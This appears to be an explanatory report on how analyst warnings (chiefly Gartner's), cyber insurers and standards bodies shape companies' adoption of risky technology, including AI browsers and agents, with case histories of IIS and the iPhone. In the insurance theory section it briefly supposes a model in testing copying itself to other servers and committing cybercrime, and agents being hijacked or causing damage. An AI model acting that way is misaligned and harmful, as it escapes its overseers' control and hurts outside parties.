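# How far analyst warnings and insurer requirements shape companies' adoption of risky technology

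## Who the private gatekeepers are and how they reach a company's decision

Private gatekeepers are non-government bodies that a company looks to for advice, approval or insurance before it uses a technology. In computing, the main ones are analyst firms that sell research on technology products, insurers that cover losses from cyberattacks, and standards bodies that write technical rules a company's customers expect it to follow. For example, in December 2025 Gartner, the largest analyst firm, advised companies to block AI browsers until they could manage the risks, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reported.

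An AI browser is a web browser with an AI assistant that can read pages and act in the user's logged-in accounts. It is one form of AI agent, an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as making purchases or sending or changing files, with little human supervision. No law obliged anyone to follow Gartner's advice. Woods and Moore, in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, call this kind of influence private governance, in which bodies outside government make and enforce rules that affect a company's security decisions. Private governance appeals partly because public rules leave so much open. Woods and Moore note that legal duties on cybersecurity tend to cover single industries and to prescribe organisational processes, with little about the technical measures a company should take.

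### Analyst firms

An analyst firm sells research and advice both to companies that buy technology and to companies that make it. Gartner's *2025 Annual Report* lists revenue of $6.5 billion, of which $5.1 billion came from research, $645 million from conferences and $552 million from consulting. The research business had 13,300 client organisations. They mainly buy subscriptions, which let particular employees read the reports and talk to the analysts who write them. According to Gartner's *Form 10-K*, its yearly filing to the US securities regulator, the minimum term is typically twelve months, and nearly three quarters of contracts at the end of 2024 ran for several years.

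Technology vendors hold some of those subscriptions. Gartner's *2024 Annual Report* puts their share at a little under a quarter of contract value, the company's measure of its subscription business. That share has probably risen slightly since. In S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Gartner, Inc. FQ4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), the finance chief reported mid-single-digit growth in contract value from vendors, against 1% overall. Gartner therefore takes money from sellers while telling buyers which products to avoid. It says it evaluates vendors through one channel and advises them through a separate one, and Gartner (2009), replying to a vendor unhappy with its ranking, denied being "pay for play". Gartner has an interest in making these claims, but it also has some commercial reason to keep the two separate, since it warns its own investors that demand may fall if clients come to think its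 views wrong or not independent.

Gartner's best-known product is the Magic Quadrant, a chart that places the vendors in a market along two axes, "ability to execute" and "completeness of vision". ZL Technologies, a software company placed in the "Niche Player" quadrant, sued for defamation and lost. In *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner Group, Inc* (2011), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that a vendor's place on the chart is an opinion that could not be proved true or false. The two axes were based on fifteen categories, only one of which directly concerned the product. The judges saw no indication that Gartner had tested any products. Its analysts formed their views by talking to customers and to references supplied by the vendors.

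An analyst firm can only advise. A company that ignores it pays no fine and loses no contract, though a security chief who approved a product against Gartner's advice may struggle to justify that decision after a breach. The advice still influences buyers. In *The Sociology of a Market Analysis Tool*, the sociologists Pollock and Williams found that technology buyers joked about the Magic Quadrant being flawed but kept using it. Vendors took it seriously too. One marketing director described a questionnaire that required a response of about 50 pages, covering everything from product strategy to individual features. A vendor that wants a better assessment may also change its product, so an analyst's warning can affect buyers who never read the report.

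### Insurers

A cyber insurer charges a premium and agrees to cover a company's losses if the company's computer systems are attacked or fail. Companies usually buy this insurance through a broker, who finds a policy and negotiates its terms.

An insurer can first apply pressure before the sale, during underwriting, when it assesses whether to cover a customer, on what terms and at what price. Underwriters ask about security controls, specific safeguards such as tested backups or multi-factor authentication (MFA), a login that needs a second proof of identity besides the password. If they dislike the answers, they can refuse cover or charge more. Charging more has limited force because most controls cost far more than the premium they would save. Woods and Moore therefore reckon that a discount matters only to a company that was already close to buying the control.

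An insurer can also write an exclusion into the policy, a clause that removes a named kind of loss from cover. Exclusions are common. Gartner, for example, discloses in its 10-K that its conference insurance does not cover cancellations due to communicable disease. The company can still take the risk, but it must pay for any excluded losses itself.

The insurer's last chance comes after a loss, when it can contest the claim. Woods and Moore cite *Columbia Casualty Company v. Cottage Health System*, which they describe as the first case of its kind. The insurer denied cover because the policyholder had left some systems on factory default settings and kept using others for which security patches no longer existed, after stating otherwise in its application. Woods and Moore also report a common view in the trade that the policyholder should have negotiated the terms the insurer relied on out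 of the contract, which suggests that most buyers could.

All of this depends on the insurer knowing which risks it has taken on, and often it does not. Silent coverage is cover for a risk that a policy neither mentions nor excludes, and that the insurer usually has not priced. Affirmative coverage names the risk and promises to pay for it. An underwriter has no reason to ask about safeguards against a risk that nobody has noticed in the policy, so silent coverage protects customers without putting pressure on them to reduce the risk. Insurers mostly dealt with this problem for cyberattacks by excluding the losses from ordinary policies and selling separate cyber policies that covered them affirmatively.

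How hard an insurer can push depends on competition, because a customer who finds its requirements too demanding can switch to another insurer or go without. Insurers can therefore demand more in a hard market, when insurance is scarce and strict, than in a soft market, when it is plentiful and lenient. Brokers can also weaken an insurer's position. They earn commission, usually a percentage of the premium, so they gain more by negotiating broad cover with few duties than a cheap policy with many. Woods and Moore describe brokers steering applicants towards the insurers with the least demanding applications. Their newest market data are from 2019, when cover was plentiful, and many of the underwriters they interviewed were hoping for a hard market so that they could start asking tougher questions.

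Insurance can also increase harm through moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else pays for the loss. If insurers' efforts to prevent losses reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it, the difference is the net regulatory effect. This net reduction is what matters to anyone who hopes insurers will make a technology safer.

### Standards bodies

A standards body publishes specifications, such as one for how a company should manage information security. Its income typically comes from membership fees and from sales of documents or training. A company that wants a certificate pays independent assessors to check whether it meets the specification.

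Most standards bodies can't compel companies directly, so they depend on customers to require compliance. Customers write the certificate into their purchasing rules or contracts, and a company without one loses the sale. Where no customer asks for the certificate, a company can ignore the standard without penalty.

Payment cards are the exception. The Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council sets rules, known as PCI DSS, for how merchants handle card data. Merchants must validate their compliance every year and face fines if they lose data while out of compliance. The card companies also control access to their networks, so a shop that rejects the rules has to ask its customers to pay some other way. They developed the standard jointly and make sure they all enforce it, so a merchant cannot look for a lenient card network as it might look for a lenient insurer. Insurers could not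 easily copy this arrangement. Woods and Moore think an agreement among insurers to demand the same safeguards would probably violate competition law.

### One decision inside a company

Suppose the sales staff of a mid-sized company ask for a new tool that can act in their email accounts. The request goes first to the security chief, often called the chief information security officer, or CISO. Before the company has spent anything, the security chief may read an analyst firm's report or book a call with one of its analysts, and can then block the tool, allow it for a few people or attach conditions.

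Unless the technology is rejected outright, the purchasing department compares vendors. Analysts influence the decision again at this stage, since their rankings help decide which vendors make the shortlist. Standards bodies also play a part, because purchasing asks each vendor for its security certificates. The company's own customers may ask for its certificate too, so it could lose business if it adopted a tool that put that certificate at risk.

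Cyber policies usually renew once a year, so staff may have been using the tool for months before the broker collects answers for the insurer. The questioning can be lax. Woods and Moore found that brokers for larger clients push underwriters to hold a meeting or phone call instead of using a written form, and interviewees told them that some questions went unanswered.

The board comes last. It decides how much risk the company will accept, but it sees the gatekeepers' views only in summary, through managers with interests of their own. Those managers can use an outside body's views to win internal arguments, even if the views haven't persuaded anyone. A security chief who never liked the tool can put Gartner's advice on a slide. Woods and Moore suggest that where an insurance application focuses on legal compliance, the legal department may use it to argue for taking responsibility away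 from the IT department.

### What counts as an effect

A gatekeeper can affect whether a company adopts a technology, when it does so, and with which safeguards. Gartner's advice on AI browsers addressed all three. It called for companies to block the browsers for now, but according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*, it left room for companies that had assessed the AI service behind the browser and found its security acceptable. The three outcomes need separate treatment because a warning can change one without changing the others. If a warning leads a company to adopt two years later, with MFA switched on and the riskiest functions switched off, a survey that only counts adopters would make the warning look like a failure.

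A company can acquire a technology such as an AI browser through a software update, without making a decision that a gatekeeper could influence. Gartner defines an AI browser as one that combines an AI sidebar with the ability to carry out tasks on its own. Thurrott's news article *Gartner* points out that Microsoft Edge already meets this definition, and Edge comes free with Windows.

A harder problem is that no one can observe what companies would have done without a warning, and the warning's effect is the difference between that and what they did after it. Suppose analysts warn against a product, and two years later 60% of companies use it. If 60% would have used it anyway, the warning had no effect. If 85% would have, the warning kept a quarter of all companies away, at least for a while. The 60% figure is consistent with both cases, so adoption after a warning does not show that the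 warning failed.

It is similarly hard to tell whether insurers' requirements change what companies do. If insurers start to require MFA and most of their customers soon have it, the requirement may be the cause. But a wave of attacks could have frightened insurers and customers at the same time, or insurers may have turned away everyone without MFA, which would improve their pool of customers without improving any company's security. Woods and Moore compare premium discounts to student discounts at the cinema, which don't cause people to go to university. Similarly, a discount for controls a company already has doesn't explain why the company adopted them. The dispute with Cottage Health suggests that companies that comply on paper may not even have the required controls in place.

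Even direct observation may not show how much an analyst's warning affected a decision. In *The business of expectations*, Pollock and Williams (2010) describe a purchase that one of them observed for almost a year at an English council they call Melchester. The council was choosing software to manage its dealings with residents. Its favourite vendor was a young company that nobody there had heard of before, which already worried some of the team. An IT manager rang Gartner, whose analysts had not heard of the company either, and one of them wrote that the proposal was not necessarily in the council's best interests. The vendor protested that its product did not fit Gartner's categories. Another Gartner analyst then met the vendor, was impressed, and told the council not to read too much into the firm's being unknown. By then some members of the team had turned firmly against the vendor and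 were gathering support, and the council soon dropped it.

Pollock and Williams read this as strong influence. In their view, Gartner drew the boundaries of a market, and a vendor outside them could not get in. They may be right, but the doubts about an unknown supplier came before the phone call, and Gartner's final assessment of the vendor was much more favorable than its first. The letter may have created the opposition, or it may have been a good argument for opponents who would have won without it.

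Each kind of evidence can settle only part of such questions. Theory can show which way the incentives push, and under what conditions, but not how strongly. Historical comparison can show the order in which warnings and adoption occurred and whether the pattern repeats across technologies, but it cannot rule out another cause that arose at the same time. Interviews can show how a decision was made and what reasons people gave, but insurers and analysts have a stake in seeming influential, and buyers in seeming careful. Claims statistics can show whether policyholders with a given control suffer fewer or smaller losses. They cannot show by themselves that the control made the difference, because careful companies tend to do many things well. They also leave out uninsured companies and are hard to get. Woods and Moore observe that the few insurers that treat claims data as a competitive advantage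 tend to be the ones that hold most of it.

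## What theory predicts about insurers and advisers as regulators

### The claim that insurers regulate, and the objection to it

Economists have usually treated insurance as a cause of carelessness, because of moral hazard. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* that it can also make people and companies more careful, and that insurers already do some of the work of a government safety regulator, in some fields better than the government does.

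Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that once an insurer has sold a policy, it gains from every loss the customer avoids, because it keeps whatever it does not pay out in claims. Before the sale, it can look for precautions that cost less than the losses they prevent, require them, and lower the premium by more than the customer spends on them. Ben-Shahar and Logue expect customers to move to insurers that do this well.

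In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, they also compare what insurers and governments know. A factory owner knows which precautions the factory has taken, but an insurer with records from many factories can better judge how much each precaution reduces losses. An insurer that sets premiums wrongly loses profit and may eventually go out of business, whereas a government agency does not bear the cost of a risk it misjudges. An agency also typically requires a precaution of everyone or of no one, while an insurer can charge a higher premium to customers who don't take it, so that those who can take it cheaply do.

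Ben-Shahar and Logue accept that an insurer's interests sometimes differ from society's. Much of their evidence comes from cases such as car insurers paying for crash tests, or workplace insurers showing employers how to train staff and rearrange equipment. These cases show that insurers sometimes do a regulator's work, but not how often they do it or whether there would have been more accidents without insurance.

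Critics focus on whether losses end up lower than they would have been without insurance. Two of them, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, call the idea that insurers act as regulators the "regulation thesis", as Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* They think that insurance makes customers less careful, and that most of what insurers do about safety, such as inspections and conditions, is an attempt to restore some of the lost care. If losses are no lower than they would have been without insurance, the insurer has only limited a problem that insurance created.

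Trout also reports their related argument about deductibles, the part of each loss that the customer must bear. They argue that customers with a deductible are careful because they are partly uninsured, so insurance should not be credited with making them careful. Trout finds this misleading because even a small deductible can change behaviour a good deal, but the main objection does not depend on the deductible argument.

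### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a company expects to lose $200,000 a year to cyberattacks. A security control would cost $40,000 a year and cut the expected loss by 30%, or $60,000. The company can also buy insurance for $200,000 a year, but it would still bear 20% of any loss.

| The company's position | What the control saves it each year | Worth $40,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured | $60,000 | Yes |
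| Insured, with a flat premium | $12,000 (20% of $60,000) | No |
| Insured, with 10% off the premium for having the control | $32,000 ($12,000 plus $20,000) | No |

The company would buy the control if it were uninsured but not once it is insured, a problem known as moral hazard. The control would pay for itself only if the insurer gave a discount of at least $28,000, or 14% of the premium. The insurer could afford this because the control would reduce its claims by $48,000. But it may not know that the control works so well, or be able to check that the company uses it. It would also have to give the discount to every customer who already had the control.

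The insurer could instead refuse to cover the company unless it adopts the control. Complying would cost the company $28,000 a year, the $40,000 price less the $12,000 it saves on its own share of losses. If the alternative is to have neither insurance nor the control, the company will comply as long as cover is worth at least $28,000 more to it than the premium. That is plausible if, say, its bank or its largest customer insists on proof of insurance. A refusal can therefore work in this case even though a 10% discount does not. But a rival insurer could easily defeat it by offering the same cover without the condition, because the company would switch unless the rival charged at least $28,000 more.

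Even when the refusal works, it only restores the control that the company would have bought without insurance, so the critics are right about this company. In this example, the insurer has a net regulatory effect only if the company would have neglected the control anyway. Suppose the managers believe that attacks cost half of what they actually do. They expect the control to save $30,000, so they wouldn't buy it even if they were uninsured. An insurer that knows the true figure and requires the control then brings losses below the uninsured level.

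Unfortunately, managers who underestimate the risk that badly will also think $200,000 is far too much to pay for the insurance. They may go without it, and then the insurer has no influence over them.

### When insurers could do better than no insurance

Trout's model generalises this point. It starts from distortions, which are reasons why uninsured companies take less care than would be best for society. Insurance reduces care further through moral hazard, while insurers' efforts to prevent losses increase it. Without distortions, the insurer has nothing to improve on, so their size determines the potential for a net regulatory effect. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in the new AI insurance market. The company would benefit if this idea caught on, but it did not fund the research.

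Economists have studied judgment-proofness more than most distortions. A judgment-proof company has too few assets to pay for all the harm it might cause, so it has little reason to worry about harm it couldn't pay for. An insurance premium that depends on safety would make the company pay regularly for that risk. But the company has no reason to insure against a liability it can escape, so the law usually has to make insurance compulsory. Trout finds strong evidence of this distortion in studies of environmental damage, and evidence that compulsory insurance can reduce it. An expected government bailout has a similar effect because it also limits what the company could lose.

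Competition and financial distress also distort companies' decisions about safety. Safety research has high upfront costs and rivals can copy the results, so each company has reason to leave it to someone else. Companies may also free-ride on the industry's shared reputation. In a race for customers, new features may bring a better return than safety. A company close to bankruptcy because of poor sales has less reason to spend on precautions than one whose main fear is a ruinous lawsuit. Insurers can fund research together, and they gain from it if they cover much of the industry. Trout doesn't expect them to correct every effect of a race or of financial distress. At best, they could set a minimum level of safety.

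Some distortions arise from what people know and how they think. Buyers who can't tell a safe product from a dangerous one won't pay extra for safety. Managers tend to treat a very small chance of disaster as zero, and they may hold their posts for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter. Insurers have some advantage here because regulators make them plan for rare events. European rules, for example, require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence. A later essay, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), cites nuclear power as a success. Insurers estimated one serious incident in roughly 400 years of reactor operation, which proved about right, while a government report of the time estimated one in 20,000 years. That is a single industry, and Trout also finds that insurers failed badly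 with risks they had not thought of, such as losses from business closures during the COVID-19 lockdowns.

Whether insurers realise this potential depends partly on the policyholder. Inspecting a customer costs about the same whether the policy is large or small, so insurers give large companies safety audits and advice but sell small ones a standard policy. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies covering more than about $100 million. The policyholder's attitude also matters. Trout cites an American study in which safer drivers tended to volunteer for monitoring by their insurer, and then became 30% safer still. The study is useful because it separates the effect of monitoring from the tendency of safer drivers to volunteer for it. Trout says that few other studies have been strong enough to settle whether insurance itself reduces losses.

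Insurers regulate best when the law is stable, losses appear soon after the mistakes that caused them, and the technology changes slowly enough for past claims to be a guide. They struggle with criminals, who change their methods in response to defences. Unclear liability is also a problem, because an insurer pays for what its customer is liable for, which may differ from the harm the customer does. If lawyers can reduce liability more cheaply than engineers can reduce accidents, the insurer has reason to pay for lawyers. Some cyber insurers have done so, even keeping investigators' findings from the company that was attacked.

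Scholars on both sides agree that some insurers are better placed than others to act as regulators. Mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders, have a direct interest in preventing losses, and specialists learn their customers' business. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only nuclear power, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and sets premiums partly by what the inspections find. The effect of competition is less clear. It can encourage insurers to offer better safety advice, but also to underprice a new risk to win customers and collect data. In a market with few insurers, each keeps more of the benefit from any research it pays for.

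### What the model implies for ordinary use of AI agents

The model predicts that insurers will improve safety most for catastrophes that harm outsiders, and least for small losses and for product accidents, which harm the company's own customers. Customers can punish a company for a dangerous product by paying less for it or buying another, but someone who lives downriver from a chemical plant can't do either. Companies also learn to be careful from frequent small losses without an insurer's help, but they don't learn this from rare disasters. An insurer with a large policy at stake can't wait for a few disasters to happen before it studies the risk.

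Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Trout reports that insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes increased harm, or at best reduced it slightly, while insurance against large oil spills and leaking storage tanks reduced it. The comparison spans different countries and industries, so severity may not be the only reason for the difference. Companies will also find insurance hardest to buy where the model predicts the largest benefit, because insurers often respond to a new catastrophic risk by refusing to cover it, as many did with terrorism after the attacks of September 2001.

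Ordinary company use of AI agents mostly falls at the weak end. If an agent deletes files, orders the wrong goods or emails a confidential document to the wrong person, the loss is usually small and falls mainly on the company that chose the agent or on that company's customers. The company is also the developer's customer and can cancel its subscription. These losses are unlike Trout's example of a catastrophe for outsiders, in which a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes. An insurer's work is also harder because many companies that use agents are small policyholders, the technology changes quickly, and criminals may try to hijack the agents.

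Theory predicts that insurers will have a weak effect, but they could still have some. Companies can't yet judge the safety of agents well, so they may learn something useful from whether an insurer is willing to cover one. The losses could also be large. Trout gives the example of a coding agent that puts a fault into another company's central software and shuts down systems that many people depend on. A flaw in a popular agent could also hit thousands of companies on the same day. Each company would count only its own loss, but an insurer that covered many of them would have to pay the total, so it would have more reason than any one of them to demand safeguards. The insurer could also protect itself by excluding such losses from its coverage.

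Insurers that can't judge safeguards may still influence how much companies use a technology. Trout points out that even a crude premium, based on a company's size, industry and scale of AI use, rises as use grows. If an insurer charged by the number of AI agents, a company might run fewer of them. But it would have no added reason to make the remaining agents safer, because safeguards wouldn't lower the premium.

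### Why companies might follow advice they can ignore

An analyst firm can't withhold a policy or refuse a claim as an insurer can, so its influence has to come from what buyers learn from it, the respectability it gives to a decision, or buyers' tendency to do what others are doing.

Information is the simplest of these. A company that can't test a new technology can pay an analyst who has spoken to many other buyers. The analyst's information should change the company's decision only if it is new to the company and the choice was close enough for it to make a difference. A warning about a danger that every security chief has already read about should therefore have little effect through information alone.

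An analyst's knowledge also depends on what clients ask about. Gartner told Melchester, the English council that Pollock and Williams studied, that it had not heard of the council's favourite vendor, and mentioned that its American specialists took 400 to 500 client calls a year. The vendor's absence from those calls was evidence that few large buyers were considering it, but little evidence of whether the software worked. Gartner's information was therefore partly about what other companies were doing.

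Analysts also influence what counts as a reasonable choice. Pollock (2012) credits them with "cognitive authority" in *Why IT Vendors Should Take Industry Analysts (More) Seriously*, which they exercise partly by naming and defining new kinds of technology. Pollock thinks this can stifle novelty, but it can also make a warning more effective. When Gartner defined what an AI browser is, it gave security chiefs a category they could write a rule about. Before that, they might have had to argue over each product separately.

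Legitimacy can also encourage adoption. Pollock and Williams draw on earlier work about "organising visions", shared accounts of what a technology is for and why companies should want it. These accounts can help a manager get funding for a project before there is much evidence that it will pay off. An analyst firm that promotes a technology in its forecasts while warning about its security therefore both encourages and discourages adoption, and theory alone doesn't establish which effect is stronger.

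Imitation can make advice effective even when it contains little information. Pollock and Williams discuss Moore's law, the 1960s forecast that microchips would keep growing more powerful at a steady rate. Chipmakers believed it and paid for the research that made it come true, and each one's investment gave the others a reason to invest. A warning could spread the same way. If a few large companies postpone buying a product, others may take the delay as a sign of danger, and the vendor will have fewer satisfied customers to show to the next buyer.

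Pollock and Williams argue that a forecast may not come true even if enough people believe it, since technical and commercial obstacles remain. They borrow a distinction from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied how economic models affect financial markets. A model may make no visible difference, make some difference, or change the market so that it fits the model better or worse. Similarly, if a vendor fixes its product because an analyst called it unsafe, the warning becomes inaccurate. A good safety record two years later would then be no evidence that the analyst had been wrong.

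Advisers whose clients face no penalty for ignoring them usually face little penalty themselves for being wrong. Pollock and Williams watched a Gartner analyst revisit old predictions before more than 200 people at a conference. One, from 1996, was that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. About a decade after the prediction, the analyst asked who thought it had come true, and very few people raised their hands. A few more did when the analyst asked about courses taught partly online, and the analyst suggested that part of the prediction was coming true. An insurer that had been as wrong about a risk might have lost money on claims. However, Pollock and Williams suggest that buyers hold analysts to account more for short-term judgements than for distant forecasts, and a warning about a product already on sale is a short-term judgement.

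Analyst firms probably give more cautious security advice because they have no financial stake in the outcome. A client that suffers a breach after following an analyst's recommendation has an obvious complaint, but one that avoided a harmless product for two years may never find out what it missed. Insurers also have reason to be cautious, but they lose a premium each time they turn away a good customer, while an analyst firm can warn against a useful product without losing a subscription.

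Payments from vendors should have the opposite effect, making advisers more lenient toward the vendors that pay. Gartner's vendor subscriptions give it some reason to be lenient, but most of its subscription business comes from buyers who want independent advice. Concern for its reputation restrains a paid adviser only to the extent that buyers can detect bias. That may be hard, because an honest mistake and a favour to a vendor can produce the same report. A warning that hurts paying vendors is therefore more believable than praise for them. The warning is less believable when other clients gain from it, and Pollock and Williams note that vendors sometimes spread fear and doubt to hold back a competing technology.

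## Analyst warnings and what companies then did: web servers, smartphones and cloud computing

Three of Gartner's past warnings give a rough test of how much such advice matters. In 2001 Gartner urged some companies to look for a replacement for Microsoft's web server. In 2007 it told companies not to support the iPhone, and in 2008 it told them to assess the risks of cloud computing before using it. All three technologies later became common in business, though each warning came with conditions and the products changed afterwards. Good records exist of what happened to the web server, but those for the iPhone are much poorer.

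### Microsoft's web server

A web server is the software that sends a website's pages to visitors. Microsoft's was Internet Information Server (IIS), and its main rival was Apache, a free program. Worms are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. In the summer of 2001, a worm called Code Red infected many IIS servers whose owners had not installed an available patch. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September and also exploited known flaws.

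Within about a week John Pescatore, Gartner's research director for internet security, advised companies "hit by both Code Red and Nimda" to "immediately investigate alternatives to IIS", such as Apache or iPlanet, a commercial product. OS2World, a site for users of a rival operating system, reprinted the advice. Pescatore expected attacks to continue until Microsoft had completely rewritten IIS and tested it in public. He saw an 80% chance that this would not happen before the end of 2002.

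The advice applied only to companies that both worms had hit, and it asked them only to investigate. eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS* reported it as a call to quit using IIS immediately. The original advice was still strong for analysts, and The Register (2001) thought it about as blunt as they get. Pescatore told eWeek that after all the publicity about Code Red, any company that Nimda also infected had proved it could not keep up with IIS's security problems. A Microsoft spokesman called the advice extreme and said that Nimda had not hurt companies that had installed all the patches.

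Each month, Netcraft, an English internet research company, tried to contact every website it could find and recorded which server software each one was running. It published Microsoft's share of all sites and of active sites, a count that excludes most unused web addresses.

| Survey month | Microsoft's share of all sites | Microsoft's share of active sites |
|---|---|---|
| July 2001 | 25.9% | 27.9% |
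| September 2001 | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| October 2001 | 29.0% | 28.5% |
| November 2001 | 29.7% | 26.4% |
| January 2002 | 30.3% | 26.1% |
| April 2002 | 32.0% | 27.2% |
| October 2002 | 28.9% | 25.1% |

The fall in active sites after September was mostly due to one company's change of policy, not to Gartner. Prettejohn (2001), in *October 2001 Netcraft Web Server Survey*, attributed October's loss mainly to Homestead, which had offered free websites and now locked many users out of theirs until they paid. Netcraft (2001) gave the same main reason for November's loss. Microsoft's share of all sites rose over those two months, but that is weak evidence of companies' choices. Some of the big moves came from Microsoft persuading a few firms that register web addresses, and so control huge numbers of sites, to change software, according to Prettejohn (2002) in *April 2002 Netcraft Web Server Survey*.

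Microsoft's share of active sites drifted down over the following year and was 24.9% in Netcraft's *March 2003 Web Server Survey* (2003), but companies were not abandoning IIS in large numbers. In *The October 2002 Netcraft Web Server Survey*, Prettejohn (2002) counted 4.0 million active Microsoft sites, slightly more than the 3.9 million in September 2001, while Apache had grown from 7.9 million to 10.5 million. Some people building new sites may have avoided IIS because of its reputation. Another explanation, from Prettejohn's April survey, is that popular new programming tools had made it easier to run online shops on Linux, where Apache was the usual choice.

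The October 2001 survey also counted sites that had left IIS for other software, which is closer to what Gartner recommended. There were 131,417, including the National Basketball Association's, or about 1.5% of the 8.9 million Microsoft sites in the September survey. Most moved to Apache. Only 1,719 moved to iPlanet's server, although Gartner had recommended it by name and iPlanet was offering a discount to people leaving IIS. Prettejohn did not report how many sites leave IIS in an ordinary month, or how many moved to it from other software. The British royal family's site switched to IIS that autumn, and Buckingham Palace told Netcraft that the site's new designers had made the decision.

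The 1.5% figure is probably a high estimate of the switching Gartner caused in the first month, since some of those owners would have switched anyway and the worms alone gave others enough reason to. MCPmag's *Netcraft* (2001) reported that about 150,000 IIS sites had disappeared from the web after the worm attacks. Large companies may have needed more than a month to move complicated sites. MCPmag headlined its report on the September count "No Flight from IIS Yet", but a month later Redmond Channel Partner's *Netcraft on IIS* (2001) reported a "Whole Lotta Rippin' n Replacin'".

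Netcraft counted websites, so a host with a million tiny sites affected its totals far more than a bank did. Port80 Software, which sold add-ons for IIS and had an interest in its popularity, surveyed the Fortune 1000, the largest US companies. Help Net Security's *New Survey Finds Fortune 1000 Companies Firmly Entrenched In Microsoft Web Server* gave IIS 54.1% of their sites. Huckaby (2003), in *Web Server Market Share and HTTP Compression*, gave 53.7% for July 2003, and eWeek's *Survey* reported 54.9% in a later count. All three counts seem to date from well after the warning, so they show that large companies were not still leaving IIS by then, but not whether some left soon after the warning.

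British universities are a better comparison in one respect, because there are counts of their servers from both before and after the warning. Ariadne's *A Survey of Web Server Software Used by UK University Web Sites* found 57 using IIS in late 2002, up from 40 in 2000, while the number using the Netscape server, which iPlanet sold, fell from 13 to 4. Universities are not companies, but they had heard the same news about worms, and many chose the product Gartner had warned about.

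Some companies had rules against IIS. Halcyon Software, which sold a product for people switching away from IIS, advertised that IBM and Hewlett-Packard banned it from servers connected to the internet. Prettejohn found IIS on only three of several hundred IBM sites. Hewlett-Packard's sites ran a mixture of IIS and other software, so if the company had a ban, its staff were not following it.

### Patches, premiums and Microsoft's response

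IIS users improved their security more than they changed their software, but most of the improvement came too early for Gartner to have caused it. Each month, Netcraft tested a few hundred IIS sites that handled encrypted traffic, such as online shops. Netcraft (2001) found that the share vulnerable to Code Red fell from 35% in July to 2% in August, a month before Pescatore's advice. It credited the worm, which had frightened many owners into installing patches for the first time, and a new Microsoft update that fixed many flaws at once. Netcraft sold security testing and acknowledged this interest. It tested different sites each month, so the exact percentages are rough, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

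The improvement was also incomplete. Microsoft's update did not necessarily remove a back door that attackers had already installed. Of the sites tested in October, 11% still had one, which let intruders run commands on the machine even though the owners had fixed the publicized flaw.

The insurer J.S. Wurzler Underwriting Managers acted before Gartner did, charging IIS users up to 15% more from the summer of 2001, before Code Red struck. eWeek reported that Wurzler had surveyed the security of more than 400 companies and concluded that staff who ran Windows systems tended to have less training and change jobs more often, so patches might go uninstalled. IIS users who could prove that their patches were up to date could get a discount. This was close to what economic theory recommends, since the insurer had identified an inexpensive precaution and tied its premiums to it. But Chubb, a far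 larger insurer, was still willing to cover IIS users whom both worms had infected, if they could show they had security in place. eWeek found no insurer or broker that planned to change its approach because of the worms or Gartner's advice, so a customer who disliked Wurzler's surcharge could easily switch to another insurer.

Microsoft responded quickly. Cherry (2001) reports in *Get Secure, Stay Secure* that its Windows division reviewed its security tools and held calls with important customers in late September and early October 2001, and mentions both the worms and Gartner's advice as background. In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's employees to put security ahead of new features. The company released IIS 6, a substantially redesigned version, in 2003, which matched the timing Pescatore had predicted.

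Gartner's advice may have made Microsoft act faster, because a respected firm was now making a complaint that many customers already had. But the worms alone would have been a strong reason to act. If the advice had a lasting effect on security, it was probably through the redesign, which protected companies whether or not they had read a Gartner report. The advice seems to have had little direct effect on whether companies used IIS.

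### The iPhone

Ten days before the iPhone went on sale in June 2007, Gartner analyst Ken Dulaney said the firm was telling IT executives not to support it because Apple had no intention of supporting business use. Fortune's *Gartner flips its iPhone bozo bit, gives it the green light* (2008) cites the remark, along with Dulaney's description of the device as "basically a cellular iPod with some other capabilities".

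Gartner followed with a research note on the eve of the iPhone's launch. Its main objection, according to a blog post that quoted it, *Seven reasons why iPhone's not fit for prime enterprise time* (2007), was that companies could not secure and manage the iPhone to the level Gartner expected of smartphones. Gartner said that IT departments unable to refuse the iPhone "for political reasons" could put it under a special "concierge" level of support.

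Dulaney didn't object to employees buying iPhones for themselves, but he saw a problem when they asked to connect the phones to company systems. "We're giving backing to IT managers faced with users who want support," he told InformationWeek. On this account, Gartner was partly selling support for a refusal that many IT managers already wanted to make.

Forrester, a rival analyst firm, published ten reasons not to support the iPhone in December 2007. Fortune's *Top 10 reasons IT won't support the iPhone* (2007) reported that Forrester also predicted the phones would get into companies anyway, because top executives were buying them and expecting help from IT. An IT manager could cite Gartner's note to refuse a junior employee, but might find it harder to refuse the chief executive.

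In March 2008 Apple announced that the next version of the iPhone's software would work with Microsoft Exchange, the email system many companies used. Companies would be able to require complex passwords and erase a lost phone remotely. Gartner improved its assessment within two weeks. MacDailyNews' *Gartner upgrades its enterprise recommendations for iPhone 2.0* (2008) quoted Gartner's view that Apple had corrected "the basic omissions of the first iPhone release, noted by Gartner early on".

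After the new software came out, techpartner.news' *Gartner green lights iPhone 2.0 for the enterprise* reported that Gartner found the iPhone acceptable "at the appliance level" but advised companies to expand its use slowly. The phone enforced only four of 46 possible Exchange security policies. Dulaney told InternetNews in August 2008 that companies could accept the phone if it was as secure as the other handsets they used.

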